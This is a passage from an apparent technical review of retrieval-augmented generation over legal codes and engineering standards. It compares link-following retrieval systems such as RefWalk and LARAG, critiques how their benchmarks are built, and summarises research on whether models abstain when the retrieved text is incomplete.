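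The test had 150 questions, of which 85 required a figure or table and 30 had no answer in the manual. With Claude Fable 5 writing the answers, GEMS-RAG scored 88.08 out of 100 and earned full credit on 80% of questions. Across the three models tested, its full-credit rate was about 48 to 50 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing system. Linking does not guarantee such results, since GraphRAG, which also uses a graph, did much worse at retrieval than BM25.

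It is unclear how much GEMS-RAG's links contributed, because the published ablation table doesn't include a test without graph expansion. Of the three components it does test, removing the reranker lowered the score by 4.65 points, while removing either the figure filter or the bonus for sections named in the question lowered it by less than 0.3.

Most of the questions also don't need another clause. Of the 40 answerable example questions in the paper, 33 rely on a single section, often together with its own table or figure. One is about the minimum size of a STOP sign on a multi-lane road. This size is an exception to the general rule, but both are in the same section. The paper's "recall at 5" is between 86.7% and 88.0%, but a question counts as a success if at least one relevant passage appears, so finding a rule without its exception would still count.

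Azad and colleagues report that answers still lost points mainly for leaving out definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations, and less often for reaching the wrong conclusion. Better use of links could plausibly supply some of the missing details.

Online manuals often contain links already. *LARAG* (Bolognesi, Estatico and colleagues, 2026) uses the hyperlinks in the documentation for Rulex, a data-management platform. The system stores each link with the twelve words around it. After a search returns five passages, it follows one link from each and chooses a passage from the linked section using the surrounding words, not the question, so it can select a passage that differs from the question.

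Documentation experts wrote 20 questions based on what users often ask. The researchers ran each question with four prompts and compared the answers with the experts' own. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare meanings.

| | Average passages | Average tokens | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages, no links | 5 | 1,135 | 0.8360 |
| Ten passages, no links | 10 | 1,853 | 0.8378 |
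| Five passages plus links | 8 | 1,527 | 0.8382 |

The linked version used 18% fewer tokens than the ten-passage search, but its quality score was only 0.0004 higher, a negligible difference. It scored higher on ten of the questions and lower on the other ten. Its largest gain, from 0.798 to 0.814, was on a question about how to install the software and what it requires. The links led to the full list of prerequisites, while the ten-passage search found only part of it. Without that question, the linked version would have scored slightly lower on average than the ten-passage search. One question is weak evidence, but the results are what we would expect if links help only when the answer depends on the linked text.

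Following too many links hurt results more than following a few helped. In an earlier trial with seven questions, settings that brought in 40 or 41 passages scored about 0.80, compared with 0.8253 for the chosen setting.

Engineering codes have more exceptions than software manuals. In *Advancing engineering research through context-aware and knowledge graph–based retrieval-augmented generation*, Ghosh and Mittal worked with practising engineers on questions about the 2017 US National Electrical Code that depend on its tables or exceptions. The median correctness score rose from 0.62 out of 1 with ordinary passages to 0.83 when a language model had added a short explanation of each passage's place in the document (*p* < 0.0001).

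One question was about the correction factor for solar cables at 55°C. With ordinary passages, the system took 0.70 from a general table. With the explanations, it found the right value, 0.67, in the table for solar installations. This is a case of a specific provision displacing a general one. But the explanations describe where a passage belongs and don't add the text it cites, so the study doesn't test whether linking clauses to their references helps.

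The comparison also has flaws. In one of the three published examples, one system was asked for a "correction factor" and the other for an "adjustment factor", the term the code uses. Ghosh and Mittal themselves found that questions in the code's own wording get more accurate answers. Another example concerned two wires connected in parallel, where the protection must still work if one of them is disconnected. The answer written with the explanations omitted the disconnection but still scored 0.80.

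Both versions still hallucinated on rules that refer to other sections. The researchers also tried graphs, but built them from research papers and technical reports on power grids rather than from the electrical code, and published sample answers without scores. They considered graphs a poor fit for documents with many numerical tables.

### Index size, updates and repeated text

Copying cited text into every passage can make an index much larger. At the 5G specifications' average of 1.65 references per passage, including the cited clauses and the clauses they cite would produce about 5.4 times as much text as the passage alone (1 + 1.65 + 1.65²), minus any repeated clauses. RegulaRAG instead stores only the identifiers of the cited paragraphs and fetches their text when it assembles the context. The links take little space, and GEMS-RAG has only about two per node.

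A graph of explicit references, like the one in the ETSI study, needs only text patterns and a table of contents. Generating text with a language model takes more computation. The explanations that Ghosh and Mittal added made each passage two to three times as long, and they estimate that having a model extract a graph of concepts takes five to ten times as many tokens as embedding the same document.

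The designs differ most when a document changes, for example if a new edition of the second standard rewrites clause 4.1, the method for testing relief valves.

| Design | Work needed after the change |
|---|---|
| Enriched passages | New embeddings for 4.1 and for every passage whose closure includes it |
| Smoothed embeddings | A new embedding for 4.1 and new averages for it and its neighbours |
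| Neighbours added after the search | A new embedding for 4.1 and a check of its links |

If hundreds of clauses cite a definition, the first row could mean replacing hundreds of embeddings. Storing identifiers instead of copies ensures that the model receives the current text, but the search would still use the old wording until the software recomputed the embeddings.

A new edition can also renumber clauses and break links. Bolognesi and colleagues' system ignores any link whose target it can't find. In a software manual, this may leave out some background, but in a set of standards it could remove an exception from every answer without warning. The software should therefore report broken links to whoever maintains the index. Bolognesi and colleagues also warn about links that still work but lead to outdated pages.

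Another drawback of enriched passages is that they repeat text in the index, even if the software stores only identifiers. If ten clauses cite 7.2, the embeddings of all ten reflect its wording, and a question about testing relief valves may match all of them. RegulaRAG removes duplicate paragraphs only after the search has chosen its 30 passages, so these near-copies can displace other relevant clauses.

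Adding neighbours after the search avoids such repetition, since the index holds each clause only once. But the exception in 7.6 reaches the model only if the search finds 7.2 and the ranking keeps 7.6 from among the many neighbours of 7.2. The ETSI formula gives a citation the same weight whether it creates an exception or mentions a clause in passing. RefWalk, a system for regulations, records the type of each link, so a ranking could put exceptions first.

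## What happens when an answer needs every relevant provision?

Compliance questions often depend on provisions at several levels of authority, and leaving out any of them can change the answer. Suppose a South Korean university with a government research grant wants to pay an outside partner more than it had planned. In the 2026 texts, the following provisions matter:

- Article 13(4) of the National Research and Development Innovation Act (*국가연구개발혁신법*, 2026) requires the university to follow the science ministry's spending rules, including those on which changes need prior approval;
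- Article 27(3) of those rules, the Cost-Use Standards (*국가연구개발사업 연구개발비 사용 기준*, 2026), requires approval if the university has contracted out part of the project and raises the payment by 20% or more;
- Article 28(5) requires approval for any change to planned payments to a foreign partner in joint research, unless only the exchange rate has altered the amount;
- Article 11(2) of the Act leaves the procedure for amending the funding agreement to a presidential decree.

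A 10% increase therefore needs approval if the money goes to a foreign partner in joint research, but not if it pays for contracted-out work. Articles 12 and 13 of the Cost-Use Standards define the two kinds of payment. If the search returns only Article 28(5), the model receives a rule that looks complete because it includes an exception, but the rule may not apply.

### A benchmark built from research-funding rules

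Ju and Lee built the RegOps-Bench test from 12 Korean documents with 718 articles. The documents fall into five tiers: statutes, decrees, ministerial rules, notices such as the Cost-Use Standards, and a practitioners' manual. Seven govern research funding. Two cover value added tax, which comes up in questions about eligible costs. The other three belong to the Science and Technology Basic Act and serve as distractors because they have similar wording but Ju and Lee consider them legally irrelevant to the questions.

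The test has 231 questions. Of these, 56 come word for word from the official FAQ of a government institute that funds research. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, wrote the other 175 based on those 56. For each one, it received the governing articles, a question type and a target difficulty, and wrote an inquiry from someone in a particular situation. A question needs 3.65 references on average.

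The difficulty level depends on the references a question needs, not on how hard its wording is.

| Level | Main criteria | Questions | Average references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One reference and no condition | 48 | 1.31 |
| 2 | Two or more references, or a condition | 81 | 2.19 |
| 3 | Another document, or at least four references | 45 | 5.69 |
| 4 | A condition together with another document, a penalty or several types of institution | 57 | 6.11 |

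(The level 1 average is above one probably because Ju and Lee completed and corrected some of the lists after the model had written the questions.)

### How RefWalk searches

RefWalk, Ju and Lee's system for such questions, starts from a graph of the documents. Software builds the graph using only text patterns and gives each of its 3,942 links one of six types. For example, the phrase "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" creates a delegation link from the law down to the decree and a matching link back up. Other types record citations, definitions, required forms and which article a paragraph belongs to.

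None of the six types marks an exception, so clause 7.6 in the relief-valve example would have an ordinary citation link to 7.2. Ju and Lee describe return links only for delegation, so RefWalk might not get from 7.2 back to 7.6.

When a question arrives, the system works as follows:

1. A language model reduces the question to a topic and up to four conditions: who is acting, when, how much is involved and any other circumstances. "Do I need prior approval to buy a GPU for 30 million won or more?" becomes the topic "prior approval for equipment purchase" with the conditions "before purchase" and "30 million won or more".
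2. The software writes three versions of the query: the original question, the topic and conditions alone, and both together.
3. It searches by meaning with the combined version. From the best ten results, it follows citation and delegation links for one hop and adds the provisions it reaches, multiplying their scores by 0.7 because the evidence for them is indirect.
4. A reranker compares the candidates with each of the three versions, which produces three rankings.

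The abstract version of the question is meant to find provisions that don't share the original question's details. For example, a general rule on prior approval may never mention a GPU, but it should match the topic.

RefWalk merges the three rankings with a variant of reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) that takes the highest of the three values instead of adding them:

RRM(*d*) = max 1 / (*k* + rank(*d*))

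An exception might rank first for the abstract version but 40th for the other two, while a loosely related article ranks fifth for all three.

| | Ranks | RRF score with *k* = 60 | RRM score with *k* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | 1, 40, 40 | 0.0364 | 0.0164 |
| Loosely related article | 5, 5, 5 | 0.0462 | 0.0154 |

RRF would rank the related article first, while RRM would rank the exception first. In the experiment, RRM raised overall recall at 10 only slightly, from 62.9% to 63.8%. The whole gain came from the 45 questions at level 3, where recall rose from 36.2% to 44.0%. RRF did slightly better at the other three levels.

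A final step multiplies the score of any passage from the manual by 0.7, so that binding rules come first. Ju and Lee call this a soft tie-break and expect strong matches from the manual to still appear in the results. But with *k* at 60, a manual passage that ranks first scores 0.7/61, or 0.0115, about the same as a passage from any other source that ranks 27th. Manual passages will therefore almost never reach the first ten results. This probably explains why the results were identical for every value of *k* that Ju and Lee tried from 30 to 200.

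### How often does the search find everything?

The table compares RefWalk with plain search by meaning, using the same embedding model.

| Level | Recall at 10, plain search | Recall at 10, RefWalk | Full coverage at 10, plain search | Full coverage at 10, RefWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 90.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 73.3% | 48.1% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 44.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
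| 4 | 35.0% | 43.4% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

RefWalk and plain search both do well when one article is enough. At the two hardest levels, RefWalk found every needed article for 15 of 102 questions, compared with nine for plain search. At level 4, it doubled the number of questions for which every needed article was found, but only from three to six.

Recall understates how often retrieval misses a needed provision. At level 4, RefWalk found 43.4% of the needed articles but the complete set for only about one question in ten. The gap can be wide even when recall is high. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a study of the rules that determine which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized, retrieved the provisions in force in each of 12 years. A five-year rule of thumb for choosing transitional provisions found 91% of what was needed, but the set was complete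 in only three years. Reading the start and end dates in the provisions made the set complete in all 12.

One of the level 4 questions that Ju and Lee publish in full resembles the example at the start of this section. An institution has contracted out development work jointly to a foreign university and a foreign laboratory, wants to increase the budget, and asks how to handle the transfer and the paperwork. RefWalk's answer cited Article 24 of the decree and Article 28 of the Cost-Use Standards, two of the five articles needed. It told the institution to get approval for the increase unless exchange rates alone caused the change.

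The answer left out Articles 12, 13 and 27. In the March 2026 text, these articles separate contracted-out work from joint research and set the 20% threshold for contracted-out work. Everything the answer cited was correct, so its citation precision was perfect. But it applied the rule for joint research and did not address whether the payments fell under the rule for contracted-out work.

Some of the missing provisions may not have been in the index. Of the 844 references in the answer key, 27 (about 3.2%) point outside the graph. If the index lacks those articles too, no search could find everything needed for the questions that depend on them. This problem can be much larger for companies. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public-law exams, takes its correct provisions from the model solutions. An index of federal law alone could supply at most 54.2% of them, and adding Bavarian state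 law raised the limit to 91.3%. A compliance team that has loaded the statute but not the notices faces a similar limit, however good its search is.

### What do the links contribute?

RefWalk differs from plain search in several ways, so the table above doesn't isolate the effect of the links. To measure that effect, Ju and Lee added only the graph to an ordinary search with a reranker. Full coverage rose from 39.0% to 43.3%, a net gain of ten questions out of 231, and recall rose from 57.9% to 60.6%. Adding the rest of RefWalk raised full coverage to 45.9%.

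On 100 questions about HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules, recall was 94% both with and without the links. Most of those questions need only one rule, which an ordinary search already finds, so links add little. This fits the results in the previous section, where links rarely helped with questions that a single passage could answer.

LightRAG and HippoRAG-2 also use graphs, which they build with a language model, but they reached full coverage of only 32.5% and 29.9%, compared with 38.5% for plain search by meaning. Ju and Lee attribute this to the graphs no longer distinguishing legal citations from other connections. Building RefWalk's graph required no calls to a language model, while building LightRAG's required 2,329.

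*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on 876 real questions about Korean fire-safety law. The questions come from a government petition portal, where fire officials cited the relevant provisions in their replies. One person asked whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is legally "windowless", a status that can make sprinklers compulsory. The fire-safety decree defines a windowless storey but leaves the measurement of floor area to a decree under the Building Act. The answer therefore depends on the building decree, although the fire-safety decree closely matches the question.

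Chae and colleagues move provisions up the ranking when the best search results link to them. With the embedding model that Ju and Lee also used, this raised recall at 10 from 48.7% to 53.3%. With a different model, BGE-M3, recall rose only from 53.8% to 54.7%. BGE-M3 without links therefore did slightly better than the first model with them. Both studies suggest that links help by a few percentage points. A company should compare embedding models before attributing an improvement to the graph.

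Following links also retrieves provisions that the answer doesn't need. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, even for the method that found every required provision, only 37% of the provisions it returned were required, mainly because it added every decree article one link away. The model that writes the answer then has to separate the required provisions from the rest.

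### Tying each claim to a rule

An ordinary system writes its answer as free text and lists its sources at the end, so the reader has to guess which source supports which statement. RefWalk instead requires the model to list the claims it draws from each retrieved article under a heading with that article's identifier. The model then writes the final answer from those claims.

One published example asks whether a change to the budget of a project with an overseas partner needs approval, and whether the same applies if only the exchange rate has caused the change. RefWalk put the requirement and the exchange-rate exception under both Article 28 and Article 73, the general list of changes that need approval, and answered correctly. (The question itself seems confused. It describes a budget shortfall caused by a fall in the foreign currency, which would normally make a budget in won go further.)

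To test the form, Ju and Lee gave the model the same retrieved provisions but let it write freely. The model was Qwen3.6-35B.

| | Free text | Claims tied to rules |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Citation recall | 56.3% | 53.6% |
| Claim precision | 36.1% | 43.2% |
| Claim recall | 51.3% | 47.4% |

With the form, the model cited fewer wrong articles and made fewer claims that were not in the reference answer, but it also left out more of what was needed. Citation precision rose more for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 40.0% to 57.1%.

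However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the form. The instructions that accompany the form also give the model the topic and conditions, and tell it to look for exceptions whenever the question leaves a condition open. The free-text instructions do neither, so any of these differences could have affected the answers.

The form ensures that every claim has an article above it, but not that the article supports the claim. Even with the form, about a third of the citations were wrong. *An Ontology-Guided Multi-Anchor Graph Retrieval Framework for Traffic Legal Liability Determination* (2026) describes a design that addresses this weakness, although its scores would not be a fair comparison because the system is for Chinese-style liability questions. It instructs the model to include exact phrases from the law as evidence. Software can check that a quoted phrase appears in the law,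 but a person still has to judge whether it proves the point.

### Adding neighbouring provisions as distractors

In another test, Ju and Lee bypassed the search and chose the context themselves. They first supplied only the correct provisions, then added distractors from one hop away in the citation graph, the provisions a system following links would likely retrieve. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B, with each system's own search results for comparison.

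| Context | Citation precision, free text | Citation precision, tied to rules | Citation F1, free text | Citation F1, tied to rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct provisions | 100% | 99.6% | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| Correct provisions and neighbours | 82.3% | 85.2% | 70.3 | 67.4 |
| Each system's own search results | 52.3% | 68.0% | 46.7 | 54.9 |

Supplying every relevant provision doesn't ensure that the answer will use them all. The 100% precision in the first row means little, because the context contained no wrong provision to cite. With precision at 100%, the F1 score of 82.9 means that the model left out some of the correct provisions.

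Once the neighbours were present, the free-text method began to cite them, and its precision fell by almost 18 points. The rule-bound form's precision fell by about 14 points and ended 2.9 points higher than the free-text method's. The rule-bound form still had a lower F1 because it omitted more of the correct provisions. Much of RefWalk's large lead in the last row must come from its better search results, since the form alone gave no such advantage when both methods had the same context.

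Ju and Lee accept the omissions because they consider a false citation worse than a missing one. But in the question about foreign contractors, leaving out an article such as Article 27 could change the answer.

The claims themselves improved surprisingly little with ideal context. The free-text method's claim F1 rose from 37.7 with its own search results to 44.0 with only the correct provisions. Part of the remaining shortfall may come from the scoring, in which a language model matches each claim against the reference answer and gives half credit if a condition is missing. But the result means that even a perfect search would leave much of the problem unsolved.

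### Can the answer key be trusted?

The answer key decides what counts as complete, and four fixed rules largely determine its contents:

- every question gets the controlling document for its subject, which is usually the Cost-Use Standards;
- where parallel rules exist for government institutes, universities, other non-profits and companies, the key includes all of them, along with provisions that one article applies to another case by reference;
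- questions about exceptions get Article 73 on prior approval;
- questions about penalties get two further articles, on settling accounts and on disallowed costs.

Fixed rules make the answer key consistent and easy to reproduce, and the rule on parallel provisions helps when a question doesn't specify which provision applies. For example, one question asks for the maximum staff bonus without naming the type of institution. The limit for a university is 10% of its total indirect costs for the year, while the limit for a company is 10% of the indirect costs of the one project, so an adviser who doesn't know which type is asking needs both.

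But some of these rules follow the same kinds of reference that RefWalk follows, so the test favours a system built on them. The rules also add the same articles repeatedly. The five most cited account for 199 of the 844 references, almost a quarter, so a search could raise its score by favouring them. The fire-safety results are useful here because officials chose those provisions when they answered the public. *KoBLEX* (2025), another Korean test, takes some of its provisions from those cited in court decisions.

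Four practitioners reviewed 60 of the questions for Ju and Lee. They rated the model-written questions almost as realistic as the official ones, with averages of 4.67 and 4.71 out of 5. No two reviewers agreed that any question's list of rules lacked a necessary one, but for 12 of the 47 model-written questions, at least two thought the list included unnecessary rules. A search can fail the full-coverage test on such questions by missing only unnecessary rules, so the low figures at levels 3 and 4 probably overstate the problem somewhat.

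The choice of distractors is also open to question. Training slides from the National Research Foundation of Korea (*국가연구개발사업 연구개발비 관리∙정산 교육*, 2026) cite Article 28 of the Science and Technology Basic Act as the basis for the official guide to research equipment. That guide appears to be one of the benchmark's seven main documents. Article 23(4) of the Cost-Use Standards also cites the decree under that Act. A search that returned the Act or the decree for a question about equipment would not necessarily be wrong.

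Scoring by article also hides errors at the paragraph and item level. When Ju and Lee required the exact paragraph or item wherever the key gives one, RefWalk's citation F1 fell from 54.9 to 38.1. Item numbers also change. RefWalk's answer about the overseas partner cited item 8 of Article 73(1), but the 11 March 2026 version of the Cost-Use Standards refers to item 7 for the same approval. By June, a casebook from the National Research Foundation (*정부연구비 사용 Q&A 사례집*, 2026) already relied on a May version, and it warns that amendments may change its answers.

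The largest doubt concerns the model-written questions, which make up three-quarters of the test. They need 4.1 references on average, compared with 2.21 for the official questions, and about 32% of them require more than one document, compared with 12.5% of the official ones. Their answers also follow a different pattern.

| RefWalk's citation F1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
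| Model-written questions | 87.3 | 71.6 | 29.0 | 30.3 |
| Official questions | 47.3 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 53.2 |

The steep decline from easy to hard appears only in the questions the model wrote. RefWalk did about equally well on the official questions at every level, and at level 1 it did much worse on them than on the model-written ones. These scores are rough because each level has only 9 to 26 official questions, but they suggest that the levels reflect how the model constructed its questions more than what makes a real inquiry hard. Ju and Lee don't report full coverage separately for the official questions, so it is unclear how often RefWalk would find every provision a real inquiry needs.

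## Is incomplete source text better than none?

Searches often miss a provision needed for the answer, so the model has to work from incomplete text. This usually produces more correct answers than no text, but it can lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have declined to answer. Whether incomplete text helps depends largely on whether the model detects that something is missing.

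In the relief-valve example, the model could face any of three conditions:

- with no source text, it has only what it retained from training, so it may guess a common interval or decline;
- with clauses 7.2, 7.6 and 3.9 and the test method, it has everything it needs;
- with clause 7.2 but not 7.6, it has relevant text that lacks a needed part.

A clause that cites an exception is still incomplete without the text of that exception. Suppose clause 7.2 ended with "except as provided in 7.6". Without 7.6, the sentence would still give an interval, which is what the engineer asked for. The model would have to treat an apparently full answer as incomplete because of the last five words. The gap is harder to detect in the original example, where the clause doesn't mention the exception.

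### Sufficient and insufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this distinction in *Sufficient Context* because earlier researchers had mostly studied whether retrieved text was relevant. They call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. Formally, a question *Q* has sufficient context *C* if and only if some answer *A*′ is plausible given the information in *C*.

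The formal version doesn't require the answer to be true, so software can judge a context without knowing the right answer. This is a problem for standards because an incomplete context can pass the test. Clause 7.2 alone passes because it makes "24 months" a plausible answer, even though it lacks the exception.

The researchers labelled contexts automatically by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the smaller questions behind each question, answer them from the text and then give a verdict. Its verdicts matched human labels on 93% of 115 test items. Checking only whether the text contained the accepted answer matched them on 81%. The items were general-knowledge questions, not questions about regulations.

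Joren and colleagues then applied the rater to three larger datasets: 452 FreshQA questions about facts that change over time, and 500 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, many of which require combining several facts. The supplied text was sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only 44.6% of the MuSiQue questions.

The table shows how five models did on the 115 items that people had labelled.

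| | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
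| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Even with sufficient text, the models got 3% to 25% of the questions wrong. With insufficient text, they abstained at least half the time. They did worse on the larger datasets, where, with insufficient text, they tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Did incomplete text make Gemma worse?

The best-known figures from this research are for Gemma, an open model from Google. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text. They suggest that having any text at all makes a model more confident. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, quote both figures without naming the model, as if they applied generally.

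But the two figures don't appear to cover the same questions. In the charts that Joren and colleagues describe, the no-text results cover a whole dataset, while the insufficient-text results cover only questions whose retrieved text didn't contain enough information to answer them, and those questions are probably harder. Gemma was also a weak model in these tests. On MuSiQue it answered only 23.3% of questions correctly with sufficient text, compared with 83.4% for GPT-4o.

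A comparison using the same questions gives a different result. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered each dataset's questions first with no text and then with the available text, which was insufficient more than half the time.

| Mistral 7B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, no text | 6.6% | 63.6% | 29.8% |
| MuSiQue, with text | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% |
| HotpotQA, no text | 32.0% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
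| HotpotQA, with text | 46.6% | 44.2% | 9.2% |

Imperfect text increased correct answers and reduced wrong ones on both datasets. The table doesn't separate results for sufficient and insufficient text, so the insufficient text may still have made answers worse, with the sufficient text more than making up for it.

Larger models abstained less when given text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this fall is desirable because some of the text contained the answer.

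### Correct answers from insufficient text

On the three larger datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered between 33% and 61% of questions correctly when the rater judged the text insufficient. Joren and colleagues examined these answers and found several explanations:

- **Prior knowledge.** The model had learned the answer in training. The researchers think this explains most cases, although some correct answers remained after they removed questions that the model could answer without text.
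- **Partial evidence.** The text supplied one fact and the model supplied another. In one case, the text listed a film's actresses, and the model had to recall which role one of them played in a television series.
- **A lucky guess.** A yes-or-no question gives a model an even chance, and an ambiguous question may allow it to guess which meaning the questioner intended.

Some of these cases were simply labelling mistakes by the automatic rater or by the model that marked the answers.

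On the 115 hand-labelled items, which the researchers chose to be difficult, the models answered correctly 8% to 23% of the time when the text was insufficient. This lower range is probably a better guide for a purchased standard that the model has not seen in training. For a well-known public law, accuracy may be closer to the higher range. Even then, a correct answer from memory counts as a hallucination, and an engineer can't check it against the cited clauses.

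### Selective answering

Because models are often right with insufficient text, abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would throw away many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined two signals to estimate the chance that an answer is wrong:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × sufficient))

"Confidence" is the model's own estimate that its answer is correct, and "sufficient" is 1 if a rater model smaller than Gemini judges the source text sufficient and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers fitted the weights *a*, *b* and *c* to past answers. The system abstains when the estimated chance of error exceeds a threshold, which a company can set according to the stakes.

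The evaluation measured coverage, the share of questions answered, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. A system that answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 right has 70% coverage and 80% selective accuracy. Compared with using confidence alone, the extra signal raised selective accuracy by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The largest gain was for Gemma on HotpotQA, when it answered only the questions for which its confidence was highest. The signal did not improve Gemma's results on MuSiQue.

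Training a model to abstain worked less well. Mistral was trained on MuSiQue examples, 20% of which had their answers replaced with "I don't know". It then abstained on at most about 2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

Chen and colleagues built a faster check, called RINSE, that runs before the model writes anything. It scores whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient case, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model asked directly. It takes about 37 milliseconds per question.

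Neither check is likely to catch the missing relief-valve exception. Clause 7.2 offers an answer to the engineer's question, and nothing in the question suggests that the weather matters. A more useful check for standards would also look for text outside the context that cites the retrieved clauses or is cited by them.

### Removing only the cited provision

Deleting a rule shows little if the model can decide the case without it. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, asked models whether cases complied with a supplied rule, then deleted the rule and asked again. The cases covered 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. The four general-purpose models changed their verdicts in only 5% to 8% of cases, and their accuracy, initially at least 90%, changed by no more than four points. The models could answer only "compliant" or "non-compliant", so the test could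 not show whether they would have abstained. All four were open models, and none was recent.

Chae and colleagues ran a more direct test with the Korean fire-safety rules. They used GPT-4o to write multiple-choice questions from pairs of provisions where one provision leaves a detail to the other. One question is about the definition of floor area, which the fire-safety decree leaves to the building decree. They removed the questions that were answerable from the citing provision alone, leaving 3,395.

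Each model answered questions given no text, given only the citing provision, and given both the citing and cited provisions. In all three conditions, it could choose an option saying that the question could not be answered. The table leaves out these abstentions.

| | No text: correct | No text: wrong | Citing provision only: answered anyway | Both provisions: correct | Both provisions: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
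| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 25.6% | 47.7% | 81.7% | 10.2% |
| HyperCLOVA X 14B | 65.1% | 30.5% | 57.0% | 84.5% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 36.9% | 48.7% | 79.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 26.5% | 45.6% | 86.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% | 85.2% | 1.3% |

Removing the cited provision made the models abstain more often, on 43% to 72% of questions compared with 4% to 13% when they had both provisions. But most of them still answered about half the questions, even with an instruction to abstain.

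We can't tell from the table whether one provision is better than none. Chae and colleagues count every answer given with only the citing provision as wrong, even if it is legally correct. The no-text results suggest that many of these answers would be correct. The no-text prompt also lacked the instruction to abstain, which may explain why the models answered at least 84% of the questions without any text.

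Their test on 876 real questions from the public provides clearer evidence, although it doesn't measure abstention. GPT-4o answered 24.5% acceptably with no text, 44.0% with the first five search results, and 59.0% with all the relevant provisions. The other four models tested also did better with the search results than with no text. The search often missed a needed provision, so incomplete text was better than none on average.

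Chae and colleagues removed only the referenced document from an otherwise complete context, but the citing provision in their test explicitly relies on that document for a detail, so an attentive reader can see that something is missing. There appears to be no published test that keeps a rule that seems to answer the question and withholds only the exception that overturns it. The filter in the fire-safety test would have removed such questions, because the rule alone produces an answer.

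In the fire-safety test, further training on legal text made both Qwen models more accurate when given no text or both provisions, but less likely to abstain when one provision was missing. A company that trains a model on its own standards should test for the same effect.

### Gaps that the model can't see

A clause without its exception is more like misleading text than missing text. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models instructed to abstain answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when the context included a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer. Clause 7.2 is accurate, but without 7.6 it also supports a wrong answer to the engineer's question.

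Models handle obvious gaps well if the prompt tells them what to do. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote three-part questions on subjects such as UK immigration and supplied text covering only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding an instruction to answer only from the text, and to say what the text didn't cover, reduced this to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 90% to 6%, but the model then withheld answers to 7% of the parts the text did cover.

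Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the text. Where the source said that most programmes require a test score of 6.5, a model answered that "the score needed is 6.5". Dropping "most" hides possible exceptions, which a compliance officer needs to know about. One judging model found such overstatements in 2% of Claude's answers to covered parts, while a stronger one found them in 17%. The test had just 30 cases, so these rates are rough.

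Stronger models also fail when the gaps are subtle. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed one essential example from each of a set of language puzzles. The leading models almost never abstained, although they were instructed to do so when the context was insufficient.

Tests of this kind must check that the answer is no longer available. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages from a collection, and on one dataset the systems still answered 3% to 4% of the questions correctly. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) notes that other retrieved passages can make a supposedly unanswerable question answerable. Standards often repeat requirements, so a test on them would need the same check.

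### Do newer models abstain more?

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found no significant link between how often a model declined to answer and its release date or size. The study tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, whose updates add items that neither the search index nor the models' training should cover.

One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The retrieved pages predate this item and list only the older materials. Gemma 4 31B answered that the context did not contain the information. Qwen3 32B answered that the item did not exist and gave its protection as zero. If a compliance system with an out-of-date index made the same mistake, it would report that a new amendment does not exist.

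| | Correct abstentions, average |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% |
| One search | 56.4% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% |

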